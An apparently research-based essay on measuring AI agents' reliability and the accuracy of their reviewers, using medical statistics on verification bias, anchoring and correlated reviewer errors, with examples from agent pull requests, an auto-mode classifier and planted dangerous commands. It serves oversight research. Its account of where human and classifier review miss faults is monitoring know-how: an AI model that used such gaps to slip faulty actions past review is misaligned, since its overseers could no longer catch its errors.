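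*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) traces the definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. This is close to what Δ measures. People can follow advice less often without getting better at telling right from wrong. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different ways of presenting AI advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect. A drop in the approval rate after a change to the review screen is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have become more discerning.

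In a judge-first design, each reviewer gives a verdict before seeing the AI's proposal, which serves as a blind comparison for their later verdict. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual three steps, in which a person gives an initial answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo similarly label sentences before anyone considers a model's output, and a senior expert then reviews selected disagreements. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and cites Schroeder and colleagues' findings as a reason for it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély also recorded first verdicts in their study of knee X-rays, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), and used a deliberately imperfect AI and a reference from blinded readers.

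The reviewer's first verdict, given before seeing the agent's proposal, should be used to score the agent, though the final verdict may be better for deciding what to do. The final verdict is also anchored to the first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a mammography study, readers saw both the AI's output and their own earlier rating at the second reading, so the study treats the results as anchored reassessments rather than independent readings with AI. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, so an experiment in which reviewers judge first could underestimate how strongly the same proposal would sway someone who saw it at the start. Randomly assigning reviewers to either see the proposal first or judge first would measure that difference.

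Judge-first designs also yield less information than they seem to. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first verdict and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. With a good agent, the two agree in most cases, so a team may need many reviews to find enough disagreements.

A reviewer can't judge a command or code change before seeing it, but a team can still delay showing anything else that might anchor the verdict. A reviewer of the double sales tax fix could first write down what a correct invoice should contain, then read the code, and only then open the agent's summary. If permission prompts come with a risk flag, the software could hide the flag on a random tenth of them until the user has answered. The team could use those answers to score the flag more fairly, but hiding a warning about a real command is safe only if something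 else would stop the dangerous ones.

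## What happens when only some actions are reviewed?

The examples so far assumed that a reviewer judged every action. With most agents, people review only some actions, and how those actions are selected can distort the measured reliability even if every verdict is correct.

Reviewing only some actions can cause partial verification bias, a common problem in medical screening. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many of the other men have cancer. Nearly all the cancers found by biopsy are in men with a high PSA, so the test seems to miss almost none.

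Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for this bias in 1983. They also reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, found that 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### How actions escape review

Standing permissions remove actions from review for good. People presumably save them for commands they trust, so the remaining prompts overrepresent unusual commands.

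Automatic checks remove many more actions from human review. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, actions run without prompting the user if the classifier allows them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in medicine, where a patient gets a second test only if the first is positive. If the first test misses a disease, the patient never gets the second, however accurate it is.

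Some teams investigate an action only after a complaint. They find faults that someone noticed and cared about, but may never learn of a lookup that occasionally misses a record. Teams also can't see what a rejected proposal would have done, because it never runs.

In code review, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects:

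| Recorded reviewers | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

No human review was on record for 28,246 of them, or 84.1%. (The paper's text puts mixed reviews at 40% of all reviewed pull requests, but the counts in its table make it 31%.)

Duma and colleagues point out that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody looked at could be well below 84%. But 28% of the human comments were instructions to AI agents, so a recorded comment doesn't always mean that someone judged the code. Recorded review was also missing about as often for human pull requests as for agents' pull requests. In projects with both kinds, people left no recorded review on 69% of the human ones and 70% of the agents'.

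*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports a merge rate of 71.5% for what appears to be the same set of pull requests. If it is the same set, at least 78% of the merges had no recorded human review, even if developers merged every pull request that a person reviewed.

Reviewers also choose what to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Respondents said their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence of testing, and whether a person would answer questions and look after the code. If these criteria also predict sound code, the reviewed pull requests will be better on average than the rest.

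### What pooling does to the figures

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and an automatic check flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers judge all the flagged actions and a random 450 of the others. The reviewers are perfect (s = 1 and α = 0), so only the choice of which actions to review can cause errors.

| | Actions | Reviewed | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
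| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 441 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 409 | 1,041 |

The obvious calculation pools the reviewed actions. Of these 1,450 actions, 1,041 were sound, a reliability of 72%. The check flagged 400 of the 409 known faults, a sensitivity of 98%.

Both figures are badly wrong, because flagged actions make up 69% of the reviewed cases but only 10% of the agent's work. Reviewers found faults in 2% of the unflagged sample, which suggests about 180 faults among all 9,000 unflagged actions. Adding the 400 flagged ones gives 580 faults:

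| | Pooled | Weighted to full size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's reliability (θ) | 72% | 94% |
| Check's sensitivity | 98% | 69% |
| Check's specificity | 42% | 94% |

The agent is much more reliable than the pooled figure suggests, and the check misses almost a third of the agent's faults. A team relying on the pooled figures might replace a good agent and stop auditing unflagged actions, which contain an estimated 180 faults.

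Two other figures are correct without any weighting: 40% of the flagged actions were faulty, and 98% of the unflagged ones were sound. Medical researchers call these predictive values. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that they stay unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide.

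*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studied the same design for algorithms that search medical records for a disease. Reviewers read the charts of every patient the algorithm picked out and a random sample of the others. Across 162 simulated scenarios, pooling the two groups overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38. Weighting removed nearly all of this bias.

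Errors among unflagged cases can matter more than their number in an audit suggests. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes audits of labels that the language model Qwen assigned to LinkedIn records. The 650 audited records contained 73 misses and 14 false positives, but the estimated ratio was about 21 misses to each false positive. An audit of only the flagged records would have found none of the misses, which accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias that the labels caused (90% interval 57% to 99%).

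### Two ways to derive the correction

The Begg–Greenes method uses Bayes' theorem. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, set out the formula, which for a check that flags faults is:

sensitivity = P(flag) × P(faulty | flag) / [P(flag) × P(faulty | flag) + P(no flag) × P(faulty | no flag)]

The log gives P(flag) for all actions, reviewed or not. The fault rates are unknown, so the method takes them from the reviewed actions, assuming that reviewed and unreviewed actions with the same flag status are equally likely to be faulty:

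P(faulty | flag) = P(faulty | flag, reviewed)

and likewise for unflagged actions. In the constructed example:

sensitivity = (0.10 × 0.40)/(0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.040/0.058 = 69%

The denominator, 0.058, is the share of all actions that are faulty, so θ is 1 − 0.058, or 94.2%.

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same result by counting each reviewed action as one divided by its probability of review. Flagged actions were certain to be reviewed, so each counts once. Unflagged actions had a 450 in 9,000, or 1 in 20, chance of review, so each one in the sample counts 20 times. The 9 faults in the sample therefore count as 180, and the 441 sound actions count as 8,820. The method works because each unflagged action has a 1 in 20 chance of counting 20 times, so on average it adds exactly one action to the total.

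The two methods give identical answers here, but Begg–Greenes requires the fault rate for each kind of action, while weighting requires the probability of review. If selection depends on several recorded features, analysts can estimate either quantity with a statistical model. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg–Greenes to prostate screening in which the decision to verify depends on three tests.

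Selection can be very uneven without causing bias, as long as each case's probability of selection is known. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of AI that matches patients to clinical trials, audited about the same number of cases from each of four groups. The largest group made up 82% of the full set and the smallest 4%, so an audited case from the largest group has to count about 20 times as much as one from the smallest.

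Both methods assume that whether an action is reviewed depends only on its recorded features, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Every kind of action must also have some chance of review. If the team had reviewed none of the 9,000 unflagged actions, it would have no fault rate to use for them and no reviewed examples to weight.

Even when these conditions hold, the sensitivity estimate can be imprecise because it depends on so few faults. With 9 faults in 450 actions, the fault rate among unflagged actions could plausibly range from 1.1% to 3.8%. The agent's reliability would then be between 93% and 95%, but the check's sensitivity could range from 54% to 81%.

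Tang and colleagues saw this in real data. They had charts for a whole group of breast cancer patients, so they knew that their algorithm detected 63% of recurrences within three years. When they repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients and applied the weighting, 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

### Filling in the missing verdicts

Multiple imputation fills in the missing verdicts instead of reweighting the known ones. A model estimates from the reviewed cases how the chance of a fault depends on recorded features, then draws a plausible verdict for each unreviewed case. Repeating this produces many completed data sets. The analyst calculates sensitivity in each and averages the results. Variation between the data sets adds to the margin of error.

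*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a study of rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. Nurses with handheld ultrasound devices screened 11,198 Ugandan schoolchildren. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a random sample of 3,301 who screened negative. Experts who did not know the screening results read the scans.

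After excluding children with other heart conditions, the experts found 98 cases among children who screened positive and 24 among those who screened negative, for a sensitivity of 98/122, or 80%. The researchers filled in the missing diagnoses 70 times, using each child's screening result, age, sex, weight and school class. Estimated sensitivity fell to 60%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 74%, and estimated specificity rose from 89% to 96%.

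We can check this roughly by weighting. The 24 missed cases among 3,299 children imply about 78 among all 10,656 who screened negative, which gives a sensitivity of 98/176, or 56%. The researchers sampled older children more heavily, and children without a full scan were over a year younger on average. If the disease is rarer in younger children, using one weight for everyone overstates the missed cases, which may explain the remaining difference.

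Uncorrected sensitivity also varied between the four nurses, from 67% to 100%. The researchers couldn't correct these figures because the programme hadn't recorded which nurse screened the children who had no full scan. A team that wants to compare agents or model versions should record which one took each action, including actions that nobody reviews.

### When reviewers follow a hunch

Suppose instead that reviewers pick the 450 unflagged actions themselves. An experienced programmer may sense that a command is wrong without being able to say why, and the log won't contain that impression. If faulty actions are four times as likely as sound ones to be picked, reviewers will find about 34 faults instead of 9. But reviewers might also prefer short, tidy changes that are easy to judge. If that makes faulty actions only a third as likely as sound ones to be picked, they will find about 3.

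The true figures are the same in all three cases below, but the usual correction gives very different results:

| How reviewers choose | Faults found in 450 | Corrected reliability | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 9 | 94% | 69% |
| Faulty actions 4 times as likely | 34 | 89% | 37% |
| Faulty actions a third as likely | 3 | 95% | 87% |

The correction fails because it gives every unflagged action a weight of 20. When reviewers have good hunches, they pick 34 of the 180 faulty actions, so each of those 34 should have a weight of only about five. The reviewers' skill at finding faults therefore makes both the agent and the check look worse.

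The log alone doesn't show which row applies. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, emphasise that analysts cannot deduce from the data why verdicts are missing, although knowing how the study worked can help. Choosing cases for review on even a weak hunch can bias the estimates. Tang and colleagues repeated their simulations with the odds of review only 1.2 times as high for patients with the disease as for similar patients without it. The estimates of sensitivity fell, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

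If the strength of the hunch is known, Zhou's extension of Begg–Greenes can correct for it. Suppose a faulty action is k times as likely to be reviewed as a sound one with the same flag status. The odds of a fault among reviewed actions are then k times the odds among all actions with that status, so dividing by k recovers the true odds. With 34 faulty and 416 sound actions reviewed and k = 4, the true odds are (34/416)/4, or about 0.02, which again gives a fault rate of 2%.

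In practice k is rarely known, so Zhou's method uses a range. If the team believes k is between 2 and 6, it would estimate the check's sensitivity at 53% to 77% and the agent's reliability at 92% to 95%.

Arifin and Yusof compare several corrections on real data from 2,688 patients who had a scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them had an angiogram, the definitive test. Doctors had ordered one for 30% of patients with a positive scan but only 3% of those with a negative scan. Pooling gives a sensitivity of 97.5%. The Begg–Greenes correction reduces it to 81.9%. A model by Kosinski and Barnhart, which lets selection depend on the disease itself, reduces it to 71.2%.

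The lowest figure isn't necessarily the best. It implies that half of the patients without an angiogram had the disease, compared with 42% of those who had one, which would be surprising if doctors mainly referred the patients who seemed most ill. Models that allow for hunches replace one untestable assumption with another, so their results need the same scrutiny.

### Bounds that need no assumption

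We can calculate the best and worst cases without assuming anything about how actions were selected for review. In the constructed example, 8,550 actions have no verdict. If they are all sound, the agent's reliability is (1,041 + 8,550)/10,000, or 95.9%. If they are all faulty, it is 1,041/10,000, or 10.4%. The difference always equals the unreviewed share of actions, here 85.5 percentage points.

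The check's sensitivity is between about 4% (400/8,959) and 98% (400/409). The pooled sensitivity is the upper figure because it leaves out any faults that nobody has looked for.

The worst case is implausible for a working agent, but any narrower range depends on an assumption, which the team should state. For example, if unreviewed actions are at most as likely to be faulty as flagged ones (40%), reliability is at least 62% and sensitivity at least 10%. The random sample narrows the range far more than this assumption does, although it covers only 5% of the unflagged actions.

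The heart scan data give similarly wide bounds. Depending on which of the 2,217 other patients had the disease, the scan's sensitivity could be anywhere from 14% to almost 100%. Kosinski and Barnhart also proposed plotting all the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that fit the data. The plot is more informative than separate ranges because the two figures can't vary independently.

### Proposals that reviewers reject

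Bounds are more useful for rejected proposals because there are usually few of them. Suppose reviewers approve 880 of 1,000 proposals, and the team later learns that 120 of those 880 were faulty. Nobody knows whether the 120 rejected proposals were sound, because they never ran.

| | All rejected work sound | All rejected work faulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| True reliability (θ) | 88% | 76% |
| Correct acceptance rate (s) | 86% | 100% |
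| False approval rate (α) | 100% | 50% |

The earlier constructed table has the same approvals, and 80 of its rejected proposals were faulty, so θ is 80%, s is 95% and α is 60%. The bounds for θ are only 12 points apart, but those for α are 50 points apart. The outcomes of approved actions can therefore reveal a lot about the agent while leaving it unclear whether the reviewers can recognise faults.

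With an approval rate of 97%, the bounds for θ would be only 3 points apart. But calculating them requires knowing whether each approved action was sound, and the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that it was.

A rejection isn't a reliable sign of a fault either, since reviewers also reject work for other reasons, such as duplication. To estimate how many rejected proposals were sound, a team can run a random sample on a disposable copy of the project and ask an expert to judge any that are unsafe to run. Qi and colleagues did something similar with rejected performance fixes and confirmed the claimed gains in 6 of the 23 they could test.

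### When different cases get different standards

Teams often judge unreviewed work by whatever evidence is available. They might have an expert examine each flagged action but count an unflagged action as sound if nobody complains within a month. Medical researchers call this differential verification, meaning that different cases get different reference standards. METR also used two standards in its study. It treated patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected and relied on maintainers' verdicts for the rest.

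Pavlou and colleagues give an example from a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the reference standard. The researchers followed the other 74 to see whether signs of an embolism appeared. A small clot that dissolved without causing symptoms could show up on an angiogram but go unnoticed during follow-up.

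Suppose that complaints reveal only 45 of the 180 unflagged faults in the constructed example. The check's sensitivity would appear to be 400/445, or 90%, instead of 69%. The estimate of the agent's reliability would be slightly too high, at 95.6%. Pavlou and colleagues expect an error in this direction when positive cases are checked against the better standard.

The error can also go the other way, and Stahlmann and colleagues describe its direction as variable. If customers also complain about 3% of the sound unflagged actions, perhaps because they dislike a correctly refused refund, about 265 sound actions are counted as faults. The check's apparent sensitivity then drops to 400/710, or 56%. Complaints can therefore make the check look much better or much worse than it is, depending on how often customers complain about correct decisions.

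The choice of reference standard can affect how accurate a test appears. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* compared needle biopsies for breast cancer with histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, for some patients and with follow-up for others. The biopsy's sensitivity was 97% when the analysis ignored this difference, but 86% with Begg–Greenes and 87% with multiple imputation. A Bayesian method that estimated accuracy separately for each standard also gave a lower sensitivity against histology than against follow-up.

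Of the 51 methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found for studies in which some patients don't get the gold-standard test, only three handle differential verification, where different patients are checked against different standards. A team that controls its own audits can take a simpler approach and have an expert examine a random sample of the actions that drew no complaint. The share of faulty actions in that sample shows how much the team misses by relying on customer complaints. A second random sample, from the actions that drew complaints, shows how often the customer was wrong.

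## When do several reviewers make the same mistake?

A team that doubts a single verdict often asks more people or models and goes with the majority. This reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise says that decision-makers must each do better than chance and that their errors must not be highly correlated.

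Reviewers of permission prompts may fail the first condition. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. If three such testers voted independently, the majority would approve 95%. Blocking a command whenever any of the three objected would reduce this to 64%, but it would also block more safe commands, about 9% of them if each tester rejected 3%.

The second condition is harder to check, because correlated errors look like agreement.

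### Faults that no reviewer can see

Suppose each reviewer approves 30% of faulty actions (α = 0.30). If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of three reviewers approve a faulty action is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the faults are invisible to everyone, and that each reviewer misses 6.7% of the rest. Each reviewer still approves 30% of faulty work, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.30, so nobody could tell the two groups apart by testing reviewers one at a time. But their majorities perform very differently:

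| Reviewers | Faulty work approved, independent errors | Faulty work approved, a quarter invisible |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 25.2% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 25.0% |

No panel of these reviewers gets below 25%, and stricter voting rules don't help, because nobody objects to an invisible fault.

A larger panel can even make the measured reliability less accurate. If an agent is 80% reliable, the constructed reviewer from earlier (s = 0.95) approves 82% of its work, because the wrong rejections partly cancel the wrong approvals. If wrong rejections are independent, a large panel outvotes nearly all of them but still approves the invisible faults, so its approval rate is 85%.

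### Where shared mistakes come from

Reviewers can miss the same faults for several reasons:

- Some faults are hard for everyone, such as the deletion of a branch that only an absent colleague knows is needed.
- All the reviewers may have read the same misleading summary, for example an agent's claim that its tests cover refunds.
- Reviewers with the same guidelines or training have the same gaps in what they check.
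- Reviewers who see each other's verdicts may follow them.
- Reviewers who use the same AI assistant may adopt the same wrong suggestion.

In breast cancer screening, expert readers can miss many of the same cancers. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 mammograms, each read by two of eight radiologists. A single reading found 63.9% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of about two years of follow-up. Referring every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have found 68.8%. If the two readers had been equally sensitive and had missed cancers independently, the figure would have been 87%.

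Some of those cancers probably grew after the screening, so no reader could have found them. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists re-examined mammograms that two earlier readers had passed as normal but that came from women later diagnosed with cancer. They sorted the cancers into those the readers should have acted on, those that showed only faint signs, and those that were invisible even to someone who knew the diagnosis. More readers could help only with the first two groups.

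In the study by Duijm and colleagues, the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but was meant to decide before looking. The second reading raised the number of cancers found from 492 to 530, or 8%. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, where the second radiologist did not know the first verdict, the number rose from 616 to 698, or 13%. We would expect this difference if seeing a colleague's verdict makes a second reading less useful, but the blinded programme also used digital images instead of film and recalled more women.

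Adding readers from another profession helped more. In Duijm and colleagues' data, one radiologist and two radiographers, the staff who take the images, would have found 75.2% of the cancers. They would also have referred 1.96% of women, compared with 1.39% for two radiologists, so some of the gain came from flagging more cases.

Shared training and shared AI assistance had different effects in an experiment with medical trainees. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer*, had 336 novices classify 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the truth. The researchers randomly gave trainees an AI system's output during a workshop, during the test, both or neither. They then calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right, and how often it would be right if the three erred independently:

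| AI assistance | One trainee | Majority of three | If independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, voting achieved only about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, even though the trainees did not vote together or see each other's answers. Much of the shortfall may come from the choice of scans, since the researchers picked ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones.

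Using AI in the workshop made individuals more accurate but slightly increased the shortfall, from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues conclude that this training made errors more alike. Their evidence for this is weak because the significance test compares thousands of simulated committees drawn from the same trainees, so running more simulations would make almost any difference significant.

Using AI during the test reduced the shortfall to 2.3 points, even though everyone saw the same suggestions. The system was right about 25 of the 30 scans, and trainees who had it only during the test rejected its advice in two-thirds of their judgements on the other five. It therefore corrected many mistakes that the trainees would otherwise have shared, without adding many new ones.

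In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, people tended to accept suggestions that unassisted annotators would have rejected. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the software highlighted them in advance. So a shared assistant can make reviewers' errors more or less alike, depending on how often it is right and whether reviewers notice when it is wrong.

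Extra reviewers are still often worthwhile. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined doctors' independent lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Pairs of doctors were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy kept rising in groups of up to nine.

### The effective number of reviewers

A common way to express the overlap is to calculate how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The effective number of reviewers is:

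n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the constructed example with invisible faults, ρ is about 0.78 for faulty work, so three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel of these reviewers is equivalent to more than about 1.3 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent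 judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

This test treated the most common human label as correct, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the result was similar on RewardBench, which has fixed answers about which of two responses is better. There the effective number was 2.0, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little.

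The formula applies to the variability of the average vote. It assumes that reviewers have similar error rates and that every pair is about equally correlated, and it doesn't give the majority's accuracy. Two constructed panels show why. In both, each reviewer misses 30% of faults and ρ is about 0.2, so nine reviewers are worth about 3.5:

- In one panel, 8% of faults are invisible to everyone, and each reviewer misses 24% of the rest.
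- In the other, each reviewer misses 45% of the subtle faults, which make up 65% of the total, and 2% of the obvious ones.

If both panels grew very large, the majority on the panel facing invisible faults would still approve 8% of faulty work, while the majority on the other panel would approve almost none, because most of its reviewers notice even a subtle fault.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels. It estimates that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

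ρ also has to be the correlation between reviewers' errors. Two perfect reviewers always give the same verdict, so their verdicts are perfectly correlated even though they never make a mistake. Calculating ρ from verdicts alone would make good reviewers look redundant.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models are easy to add to a panel, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

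The overlap can be larger on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors matter even when only one model reviews, because the agent is also a model and can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, treating their answers as the key for marking other models. When a judge and the model it marked made the same mistake, the answer was counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because some of their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge was mistaken.

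Using a reviewer from another company may help catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Claude's reviews are also hard to verify because their records lack the original model output.

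A different reviewer can do harm if it is less capable. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a model review each solution and rewrite it if necessary, without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions passed the hidden tests 91.4% of the time. When the same model reviewed them, it fixed three and broke three, so the rate stayed the same. When GPT-5.5 reviewed them, it fixed three and broke 13, and the rate fell to 82.8%. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own solutions raised it to 84.5%. A reviewer that could only approve or reject would not have broken working code, but it might have rejected it.

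Even independently written programs can fail together. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson questioned whether such versions fail independently. Their experiment used 27 versions from two universities, written to the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable on its own, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

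### A person and a classifier on the same commands

Many agents now have both human and automatic reviewers, so it matters whether the two miss the same actions. Anthropic's planted-command experiment offers a rare direct comparison. Its classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected 6 that it allowed. The other cells follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
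|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the tester had erred independently, both would have caught about 127 commands (143 × 937/1,053), but they both caught 137. The odds that the classifier blocked a command were 137 to 6 when the tester had rejected it and 800 to 110 when the tester had approved it. That is an odds ratio of about 3.1, where 1 would mean independence. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 1.4 to 7.3, mainly because the classifier failed to block only six of the commands the tester rejected.

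The classifier tended to miss the same commands as the testers, but this made little practical difference. Both missed the same 10.4% of commands, compared with the 9.5% expected if their errors were independent. Blocking every command that either objected to would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers added so little mainly because they caught so few commands. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the total would have risen only to about 953.

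The correlation coefficient ρ understates the dependence in this table because it can't get very high when two error rates differ this much. Here ρ is 0.09, and it would have been only 0.14 even if the classifier had blocked every command that a tester rejected. The effective number of reviewers is therefore a poor summary of the table.

The table also doesn't show why the misses overlapped. Some commands may have been less obviously dangerous than others, which would make the misses overlap even if the tester and the classifier shared no particular weakness. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout the sessions while the testers' fell.

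The table also does not show whether two people would miss the same command, because it pairs each tester only with the classifier. The experiment did not test any harmless commands, so it does not show whether people and the classifier wrongly reject the same sound work. The overlap could also be larger for subtler faults, which may depend on something neither the user nor the classifier knows.

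### Why agreement can't replace accuracy

Teams without a trusted reference often report how well reviewers agree, for example with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 actions with these results:

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| A approves | 880 | 20 |
| A rejects | 20 | 80 |

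The two reviewers agree on 96% of the actions. Each approves 90%, so chance would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.78, which most teams would consider good.

If the reviewers are right whenever they agree, and half of the 40 disputed actions are faulty, the agent's reliability is 90% and each reviewer's α is about 10%. But suppose 200 of the 880 jointly approved actions also contain a fault that neither reviewer can see. The agent's reliability is then 70% and α is 70%, but the table and kappa stay the same. Any measure calculated only from the two reviewers' verdicts has this problem, unless it adds assumptions about their errors, as latent class models do.

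Changes that raise agreement may therefore fail to improve accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently increases their measured agreement, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels.

AI reviewers of scientific papers also agree with each other more than with people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Among 8,015 submissions to a machine-learning conference, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This doesn't prove that the human scores were more accurate, since acceptance is a human decision that takes reviews into account.

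A good panel can still disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. They also point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong.

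Correlated errors make unanimous approval much weaker evidence. With the same constructed reviewers (s = 0.95, α = 0.30) and an agent that is 80% reliable, an action approved by one reviewer has a 92.7% chance of being sound. Approval by three independent reviewers raises that to 99.2%. If a quarter of the faults are invisible to all three, the chance is only 93.2%, so the two extra approvals add almost nothing. In Kohli's main test, when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. That rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

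Teams commonly save expert time by sending only disputed cases to an expert. In the table above, the expert would check the 40 disputed actions and none of the 880 that both reviewers approved, which include all 200 invisible faults. Checking a random sample of the unanimous approvals could reveal such faults, but only if the expert has evidence that the reviewers lacked, such as the result of running the code on real invoices.

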